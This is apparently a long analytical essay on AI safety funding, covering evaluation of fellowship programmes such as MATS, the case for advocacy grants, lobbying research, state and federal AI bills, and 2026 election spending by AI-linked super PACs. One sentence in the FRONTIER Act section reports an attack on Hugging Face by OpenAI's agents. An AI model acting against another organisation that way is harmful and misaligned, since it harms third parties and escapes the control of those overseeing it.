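Fellowships and courses should be among the easier grants to evaluate, because a funder can find out where the participants now work. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) examined published material from 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the Horizon Fellowship. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

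Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on such programmes. This estimate is cautious, since the 2025 grants to MATS and BlueDot alone nearly reach it. Kairos, another of the 17, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

The missing comparison matters because these programmes choose people who are already keen and able. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or say how many graduates the figure covers. Even an accurate figure would be little evidence that the programme helped if 25% of rejected applicants had found such roles too.

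MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes do. In its alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. The survey also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters reads this as a sign that many fellows were committed enough to enter the field anyway. They may have been, but they could also have valued the mentor more than the money. It is safer to conclude that MATS did not need to pay those fellows to get them to take part.

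A training programme adds a worker to the field only if the graduate would not have found a similar job without it and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. Suppose a programme costs $3 million and 60 of its graduates get jobs in AI safety. If 40 of them would have got such jobs anyway, and employers would have filled 15 of the other 20 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added five workers. The cost is then $600,000 per additional worker, whereas counting all 60 graduates would give $50,000.

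None of the 17 had published anything on the employer's side of this. When a manager hires a graduate, the programme could ask what the manager would have done if that person had not applied.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get strong people into AI safety careers faster, so some fellows can be people who would have entered the field anyway. In the survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. Kidd also pointed to organisations that began at MATS. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, but it would have little effect on a job-placement rate.

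Speed is a reasonable goal if the most dangerous AI systems are only a few years away. But measuring it also requires a comparison group, because fellows can only guess how long they would have taken alone. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be good, but other funders cannot check them or use the same measures on other programmes while they stay private.

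### How a comparison could work

Thomas-Walters proposes measuring a programme's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above its admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the programme probably caused any later difference between them. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would not change how programmes select people, and researchers have already used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. Many programmes already score applicants and admit those above a cutoff, and public profiles show who works in AI safety 18 months later. The programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

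The method works only if small differences in score are a poor guide to ability, and there is some evidence that they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale, initially and again later. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

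Small cohorts are the larger problem. Suppose half of the applicants who were narrowly rejected end up working in AI safety. With 60 people in each group, about three-quarters of participants would have to do so for even a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 600 in each group, 58% would be enough. Most programmes would therefore have to pool their data, which would give an average that might not hold for any one of them.

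A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs training camps, said that its camps take about 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 together. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would therefore show nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true, so a funder can use this method to decide whether to pay for a larger cohort, but not whether the programme should exist.

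Choosing at random among good applicants would give a clearer answer. Kidd objects that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if they had to accept a lottery. Kidd also objects that the programme's most important results appear 6 to 18 months after a cohort ends. The delay is a weak reason not to start, since funders have backed such programmes for years and expect to continue. The objection about mentors is stronger, but a lottery only among applicants whom a mentor rates as equals would address much of it.

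AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes, had published the most independent evidence. It runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and it commissioned an outside review and released it in full. That review, *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, warns that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who may not have needed it. Kidd suspects that the camp paid for a review because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had no such need. If he is right, large funders could get better evidence by requiring it for renewal. Publicity has already had some effect. After the audit appeared, ML4Good released its own impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

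### Do grantmakers neglect advocacy?

Research and training receive far more AI safety funding than attempts to persuade lawmakers do. By rough estimates from 2025, direct advocacy got about 2.5% of AI safety funding, and US AI policy work employed about three researchers for every advocate. The estimates come from advocates who want to change this balance, and funders don't disclose every political grant, so advocacy's true share could be several times higher, though still small.

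Critics argue that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. Somebody has to turn a paper into the text of a bill, find a legislator to sponsor it and answer the companies that oppose it. Without that work, another paper just adds to the proposals that nobody is promoting. Critics also blame the grantmakers' backgrounds. Many used to be researchers and few have worked in politics, so they may find it easier to recognise a good research plan than a good campaign.

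Funders have given several reasons to be cautious about advocacy. A weak research grant usually wastes only money, but clumsy advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. It can also make busy legislators less willing to hear from a better group later. Tax law limits how much lobbying charitable money can pay for. These are good reasons to choose advocates carefully, but less convincing reasons to avoid funding advocacy altogether, because AI companies are lobbying the same legislators and the issue will become political whatever safety funders do.

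The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed in 2025 when its money ran out. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and by its own account three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. It also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two members of its founding team early. The group may have failed because funders undervalue advocacy, or because it had problems that would have worried any funder, and one closure isn't enough to tell which. The group also never learned what results its donors expected for their money, which they could have made clear by publishing a scoring sheet.

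The criticism fits some funders better than others. SFF supported the Center for AI Policy, and in 2025 it recommended $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project. These last four groups all try to influence legislation or public opinion, and together they account for about a tenth of the 2025 round. Coefficient Giving has funded a good deal of policy research, but its best-known grant to a lobbying group is $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. Because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money, its caution largely determines the field's overall balance between research and advocacy.

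### Too few people to spend the money well

More money doesn't help an organisation that can't find people to use it. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, but Żurek's review found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If that is right, another fellowship would mostly add to the competition for junior jobs, and a grant for an experienced researcher to start a new team would do more. Kidd's account of MATS also finds strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows.

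Nobody seems to have publicly tested whether AI safety is short of researchers or employers, though the data would be easy to collect. The field lacks researchers if organisations advertise research jobs for months without filling them, and it lacks employers if each job attracts a hundred good applicants. The answer probably differs by role, so a funder would want separate data for junior researchers, managers and policy staff.

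Grantmakers are also scarce, which matters more as budgets grow. If a funder's giving grows as fast as Coefficient Giving's but its staff does not, it has to make larger grants to organisations it already knows or spend less time on each decision. Either way, it is less likely to find obscure projects that no one else would have funded.

Having one dominant donor adds a further risk, because an organisation it rejects has few other sources of funding. SFF's panel offers a partly independent view, but it draws on the same small community. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both recommenders in the 2025 round that awarded MIRI $1.61 million. SFF's process has barred recommenders from funding groups with which they have a conflict of interest, and the main track, where the two men served, provided only $46,000 of the award. Nothing here suggests that they favoured MIRI. But the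 people who know enough to judge these applications often work for the applicants, so a new donor will have trouble finding an independent opinion.

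## What does money spent on lobbying and advocacy do to AI law?

Lobbying money pays mostly for people who talk to legislators and their staff, and for supporting research and publicity. AI companies have lobbied against bills in California, New York and Washington, and several of those bills ended up weaker or failed. But the industry did not get Congress to override state AI laws in 2025 or in the first eleven months of 2026, although its opponents had much less money.

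### What a lobbying budget buys

Many lobbyists used to work for the legislators they now approach. They know whom to call and when a bill's text can still change. A group that can't afford to hire them needs years to build the same relationships.

Access is valuable because congressional offices have little time. The head of the now-closed Center for AI Policy estimated that the average staff member could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. A lobbyist can give that person a one-page summary of a bill, a list of its supporters and answers to likely objections. This helps the office, but the lobbyist also chooses which facts it sees.

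Lobbyists also write and edit legal text. The Center for AI Policy got changes into draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. Companies do the same with the executive branch. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* relays a claim by a single anonymous person close to the White House that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, "helped guide the administration" on its December 2025 order against state AI laws.

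Advocacy groups spend some of their budget on finding allies, because a legislator who ignores a small AI group may listen to a union or to colleagues from their home state. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group, worked with a Democratic and a Republican state senator on a letter to Congress in June 2026. Lawmakers from 42 states signed it, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, 2026).

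Finally, a group can appeal directly to a legislator's voters. ARI and its partners collected more than 3,800 signatures in Massachusetts on a petition to Representative Lori Trahan, as MacKenzie reports in *Voters Warn Trahan*. ARI also bought advertisements attacking her plan to limit state AI laws. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* puts the cost of the advertisements at six figures and describes one that cut from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to a claim that Trahan was siding with "AI oligarchs".

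### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

A federal bill usually has to get through committees in both chambers, a vote in each, negotiations over the final text and the president's signature. If there are six such stages and the bill has a 70% chance at each, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to only 17%. Opponents who cut the chance at one stage to 10% lower it to below 2%, and they can choose the stage where they have the best contacts.

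Blocking an AI bill can cost little. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The block may not last, because Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

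The side that wants to keep existing law has the advantage, because a bill has to get through every stage and its opponents need to stop it at only one. When there were almost no AI laws, the industry had this advantage. Now that several states have passed some, safety groups have it when companies want Congress to override those laws.

### What research on lobbying has found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested whether the richer side in a lobbying fight tends to win. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues. The richer side was only slightly more likely to get its way, partly because most sides included both rich and poor organisations. Existing policy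 may already reflect what wealthy groups won in the past, so the study doesn't show that money is harmless. But the findings suggest that a safety group shouldn't expect to win by matching its opponents' spending.

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) helps explain why companies spend anyway. Kang used data on the energy legislation before Congress in 2007 and 2008, and the sector's lobbying on it, in a model of competing lobbyists to estimate how spending changed each policy's chance of enactment. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying was over 130%. A small effect can still be profitable when a policy is worth a great deal to the company. If $3 million of lobbying raises the chance of a $2 billion benefit by 0.3 percentage points, the expected gain is $6 million.

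*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, gives a far higher figure. It examines a 2004 law that let US multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5.25% instead of 35%. It estimates that companies that lobbied for the law spent $283 million and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for every dollar spent. But this calculation assumes the law had no chance of passing without lobbying. If lobbying raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, the expected saving was about $2.20 per dollar.

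Neither return applies to a public-interest group. A company's return is high because it keeps the benefit, whereas an AI safety law benefits everyone and brings its advocates no revenue. A donor therefore needs to know how much the money changes the chance of a good law, and Kang found that effect to be tiny. Companies also often want narrow provisions that few people notice or oppose, while safety groups want rules that some of the world's richest companies will fight.

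The small effect could still justify the cost. If $3 million raised the chance of a law by 0.3 percentage points, and the law would prevent $10 billion of harm, the expected benefit would be $30 million. For AI, however, both the change in probability and the harm prevented are guesses, while a company can estimate its tax saving fairly well.

Companies also seek influence in ways that lobbying disclosures don't cover. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that large US companies' foundations gave more to charities in a legislator's district when the legislator joined a committee important to the company. They estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending. Anthropic's promise not to use its Public Benefit Fund's equity for lobbying would not rule out such giving, because a gift to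 a hospital in a senator's home state is not legally lobbying.

### How much each side discloses

The totals below come from federal lobbying disclosures.

| Organisation | Disclosed federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024, $2.99 million in 2025 |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | $4.95 million in 2025, about seven times its 2024 total |
| Eleven large technology companies together | Over $105 million in 2025, on all subjects |
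| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 in 2025 |

Advocates often exaggerate the gap by comparing the $105 million with the $310,000. The first figure includes lobbying on taxes, competition law and other issues, while the second covers a single safety group. OpenAI's total was about ten times the Action Fund's, and Nvidia's was 16 times. Federal disclosures generally leave out advertising aimed at the public, and state lobbying is reported separately.

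AI companies do not all lobby for the same things. In early 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met senators to argue for the export controls that Nvidia was opposing.

Safety funders could close much of the gap in lobbying spending if they wanted to. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2025 were 117 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying. Tax law keeps most charitable money out of lobbying, and funders have been cautious about spending the rest on it.

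The Center for AI Policy shows how hard it is to tell what a small lobbying budget achieves. Besides its 406 meetings, it held eight congressional briefings that reached more than 150 staff members and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom it had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about security in language similar to its candidate survey. Congress did not adopt its main proposal, a licensing system for advanced AI with independent audits. A former staff member who defended the group's record still concluded that nobody really knows what it achieved.

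When the group closed, it lost some of what it had already built as well as its future output. Unlike a research paper, which remains available after its publisher closes, contacts in Congress fade once the person who made them takes another job. The group left its internal documents for a successor, which may save a new team some time but won't replace those contacts. A donor who pays for one year of lobbying and then stops may therefore lose much of what that year achieved.

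### California and New York

California's SB 1047 was the first big test. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

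The companies' opposition is documented, but any effect it had on Newsom is inferred. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. Opponents had made similar arguments and may have persuaded him, but he may already have agreed with them.

The veto delayed regulation in California by only a year. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The new law dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophes. If lobbying caused the veto, the industry gained a year's delay and a weaker law. Research also influenced the outcome, because the experts' report helped legislators write a version that the governor would accept.

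New York's RAISE Act changed even later in the process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December, and the final version dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million.

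Transformer writes that the weakening came "apparently" at the request of Silicon Valley opponents. The change in the text is documented, but this explanation for it is an inference. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, considers it a success that Hochul signed any AI safety law after the White House threatened to punish states for passing such laws.

### The 2025 moratorium and the chip bill

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that the moratorium would fail.

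A compromise had collapsed shortly before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, which gave her her own reason to oppose the moratorium. She withdrew even though Altman had given her campaign the legal maximum in 2024, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*.

ARI also took part in a petition that gathered over 60,000 signatures, described in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*. No one has shown how many senators it persuaded. It probably mattered mainly as one of many signs that child safety groups, state officials and parts of the populist right all disliked the plan.

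Later that year, Nvidia successfully lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support.

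This is the best-documented case of a company stopping an AI-related measure, but it doesn't show what Nvidia's lobbying budget achieved. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that the bill disappeared after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Few lobbying budgets could buy such a meeting. Weeks later, the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

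Nvidia's advantage lasted about a year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that support for tighter controls grew in both parties that month because of a scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of a customer accused of helping to send restricted chips to China. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the next defence package. One would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and another would require exported chips to be trackable. Congress had not yet passed the package, but Eastland notes that it has passed one every year for half a century.

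Even then, companies won changes to the details. An earlier version of the third bill would have banned firms such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain chipmaking machines in China. The version that leaders approved lets them apply for permission to do so.

Advocates who had spent years on export controls had bills ready when the scandal broke. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy usually changes little but sometimes changes a great deal at once. If AI law works the same way, a group may show a funder no results for several years, and look much like an ineffective group, before it turns out to be essential in one month.

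### Did safety groups reject a good compromise?

After the moratorium failed, the White House tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps was a statute, and opponents deny that the administration can override state laws on its own.

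The most serious attempt in Congress came in June 2026, when Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI companies into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have suspended state regulation of AI development for three years.

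OpenAI had published its own plan for federal regulation two days earlier, and Altman met congressional leaders that same week, as Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The timing doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the draft. The industry was not united behind the draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists business, labour and civil society groups among its opponents.

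Leicht argues that safety groups were wrong to fight the draft so hard. In his view, its safety gains were real, but ARI's advertisements left them out and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups fought it because they believed that waiting would bring a better deal, and because they had joined a broad alliance against preemption. The alliance's other members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier AI. Leicht concedes that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway. He worries most that other politicians will conclude that offering a compromise on AI safety will bring attack ads against them.

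The state legislators who opposed the draft replied, in a letter quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, that it would override state laws on the development of any AI model without a federal framework to replace them. Those laws could include rules against training models on images of child abuse. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026) reproduces a letter in which more than 130 groups demanded that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed.

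The text did improve when Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It left states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and required annual independent audits of the largest developers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Even Leicht called it "a good bill" in a collection of reactions that Trahan's office published.

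Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In August, the group published its own plan for a federal floor. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released an outline that also adopted a floor, under which stricter state laws would survive.

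This sequence suits the groups that chose to wait, but it doesn't prove that their pressure caused the changes. Trahan's office credits detailed criticism from groups such as Public Knowledge, which had offered from the start to help fix the draft. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, between the two versions, and made AI oversight look more urgent. The election then gave Trahan's party control of the next Congress. Any of these could have mattered more than a six-figure advertising campaign. But Trahan might have felt less need to listen to critics if nobody had made preemption politically risky.

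The new version also removes some of what made a deal possible. Technology companies wanted preemption so they wouldn't have to follow different rules in different states. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the head of one of their trade groups says the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor doesn't provide one, so companies have less reason to support the bill. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

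Enforcement may also have already weakened between the June draft and the July bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects the office that would enforce the July bill to have fewer resources than the June draft would have given the government's testing centre. A strict law could protect people less than a modest one if its enforcer is too weak.

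The FRONTIER Act had not received a vote by early December, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January has to start again. Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Whether the groups were right to wait depends on how soon a stronger bill can become law and how dangerous AI becomes before then. Until Congress acts, the state laws remain in force, but most states have no law like SB 53.

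## What did campaign money buy in elections where AI was at stake?

Two political networks, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, together spent more than $117 million on the 2026 US elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit's post-election report. Leading the Future wants light national rules for AI, and Public First wants stricter ones. Most of the candidates they supported won, but many of them would have won anyway. In the race where the two networks fought each other hardest, the winner did not have Public First's support but still promised to regulate AI.

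Campaign money can have four different effects:

- It can change who wins.
- It can get the donor a hearing from the winner.
- It can deter other politicians, who see what happened to a colleague and avoid the subject.
- It can provoke a backlash, in which voters turn against the donor's candidate or rival donors give more.

### What a gift to a campaign is worth

For the first effect, a funder can estimate the value of a gift with a simple formula.

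expected value = change in the chance of winning × value of that member over the alternative

The last term is what the funder would pay to guarantee that this member wins instead of whoever otherwise would. Suppose a funder is considering spending $500,000 on one of three races. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Race | Change in the chance of winning | Value over the alternative | Expected value |
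|---|---|---|---|
| Close primary against an opponent of AI safeguards | 2 percentage points | $40 million | $800,000 |
| Close primary against someone who would vote the same way on AI | 2 percentage points | $4 million | $80,000 |
| Safe seat | 0.1 percentage points | $40 million | $40,000 |

Only the first race is worth the money. In the second, the funder's candidate may be the country's best-known advocate of AI safety, but electing that person achieves little if the rival would vote the same way. It still has a little value, because a member who understands the subject can write bills and persuade colleagues.

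Both inputs are hard to estimate, but political scientists have some experimental evidence on the first from testing how many votes a campaign can change.

### Can campaigns change votes?

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In most of these, a real campaign contacted a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compared how they voted with how the remaining voters did. In general elections, contact during the last two months persuaded about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman treat that as zero and think the evidence could support at most one in 175.

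In a House race with 350,000 voters, one in 800 is about 440 people. Each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so together they move it by about 875 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point. Few races are that close, and the shift would be smaller if the campaign didn't reach every voter.

The likely reason is that most voters go by the party label. By the last weeks of a general election they have settled on their usual party, and another leaflet doesn't change their vote. Contacting people many months earlier often seems to work when researchers measure the effect immediately, but it fades before election day. Kalla and Broockman found an exception when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding the voters who would object to them.

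Primaries differ because all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. In seven estimates from primaries, contacting voters raised a candidate's support by an average of 4.5 percentage points, enough to decide many races. But the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4, so the true effect could be zero. For ballot measures, which also lack party labels, the estimated effect was 3.2 points, with a range that excludes zero.

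This evidence favours spending in primaries, but it is a weak guide to how much a super PAC can achieve there. The largest effects in the primary studies came from phone calls and visits to people's homes, including visits by the candidate. The other studies tested mail and recorded calls. None tested television or online advertising, on which super PACs spend much of their money.

### Do donors get more access?

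Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports an experiment run with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group. The group asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives were all from one party, and none had sponsored the bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random.

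Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Mic's *A New Experiment Reveals Who Your Congressman Is Really Working For* gives early figures for the most valuable meetings, those with the representative or the chief of staff. When the request mentioned donors, 12.5% of offices offered such a meeting, compared with 2.4% otherwise, so most donors still didn't get one.

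The offices did not know how much the visitors had given, or to whom. A legislator may listen to donors in the hope of a future gift, or to discourage them from funding an opponent. Money can therefore affect politicians who never receive it, which matters for anyone trying to measure political influence.

The experiment measured meetings, not votes in Congress. It also studied constituents, and a representative from Georgia may respond differently to an investor in California. Still, the result gives a funder who wants access a reason to support even candidates who are certain to win without the money.

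### Carrick Flynn and the crypto industry

The first well-known attempt to elect someone from the AI safety community failed. In 2022, Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran in a Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting him. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about two to one.

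FTX collapsed that November. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people linked to the company had led the effort to organise AI safety donors politically, so the collapse destroyed what they had built and discredited later attempts.

The crypto industry did much better in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million, about three times as much as the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. It mostly followed the usual practice of supporting likely winners in both parties, but it also spent heavily to attack a few critics. It put $10 million into advertisements against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who came third in her run for the Senate. The advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and did not discuss crypto, which few voters cared about.

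Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that nobody can prove Porter would have done better without the attacks. But other politicians seem to have drawn the conclusion Fairshake wanted. Two months after her defeat, the House passed a bill the crypto industry supported, with votes from both parties. The bill might have passed anyway, but the episode convinced investors in AI that they could do the same.

Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noticed a weakness in the comparison between AI and crypto before the 2026 campaign had begun in earnest. Few Americans own crypto or think about it much, so politicians could give the industry what it wanted without angering voters. But AI affects people's jobs, children and electricity bills, and much of the public already disliked it.

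### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a spokesman for Fairshake. Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who favour a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice means replacing state AI laws. Its best-known donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

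Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later that year to oppose it. Public First supports candidates who want to require transparency from AI companies, tighten export controls on chips, and keep state AI laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs separate super PACs that focus mainly on state politics (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

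| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |

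These totals are much larger than some other counts. The Intercept analyzed federal records and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries and very little into contested races after that, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million. If both figures are right, Public First spent about $23 million on primaries, little more than a third of the total it reports. Some of the rest went into later races, and the total may also include issue advertising, state elections or running costs.

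Transfers within a network can also inflate spending totals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone who adds those transfers to what the two committees then spent on advertisements counts the same dollars twice. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* avoids this by listing transfers and spending on candidates separately.

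Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million in direct contributions that year. The difference may be pledges, or money donors gave to other parts of the network.

### What Anthropic's $40 million could not buy

Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First Action could not be used to influence federal elections. The company's February announcement did not mention any restriction (Anthropic, 2026), and newspapers assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors and an Anthropic spokesperson disclosed it.

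Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). This restriction covers all $40 million and is broader than the one the company described in April.

It still leaves room for advertising that helps politicians. Before the April report, Public First Action had run advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. Tax law doesn't necessarily treat such advertisements as campaigning, because they don't tell anyone how to vote.

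Transformer argues that the silence about the restriction probably helped Public First. Politicians believed that a very rich company backed the group and would keep funding it, and that belief could reassure allies even if the group spent nothing on elections. Kalla and Broockman's access experiment suggests that such beliefs can matter. But a reputation like that is fragile, and Transformer's report revealed that the group had less to spend than people had thought.

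Anthropic's share of Public First Action's funding is unclear. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that the group had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gave the same total on 30 June, three weeks before the second gift. Unless the June figure already included that gift, the total should have reached at least $100 million by late July, and Anthropic's share would be 40% or less.

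Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### Employees' gifts to candidates

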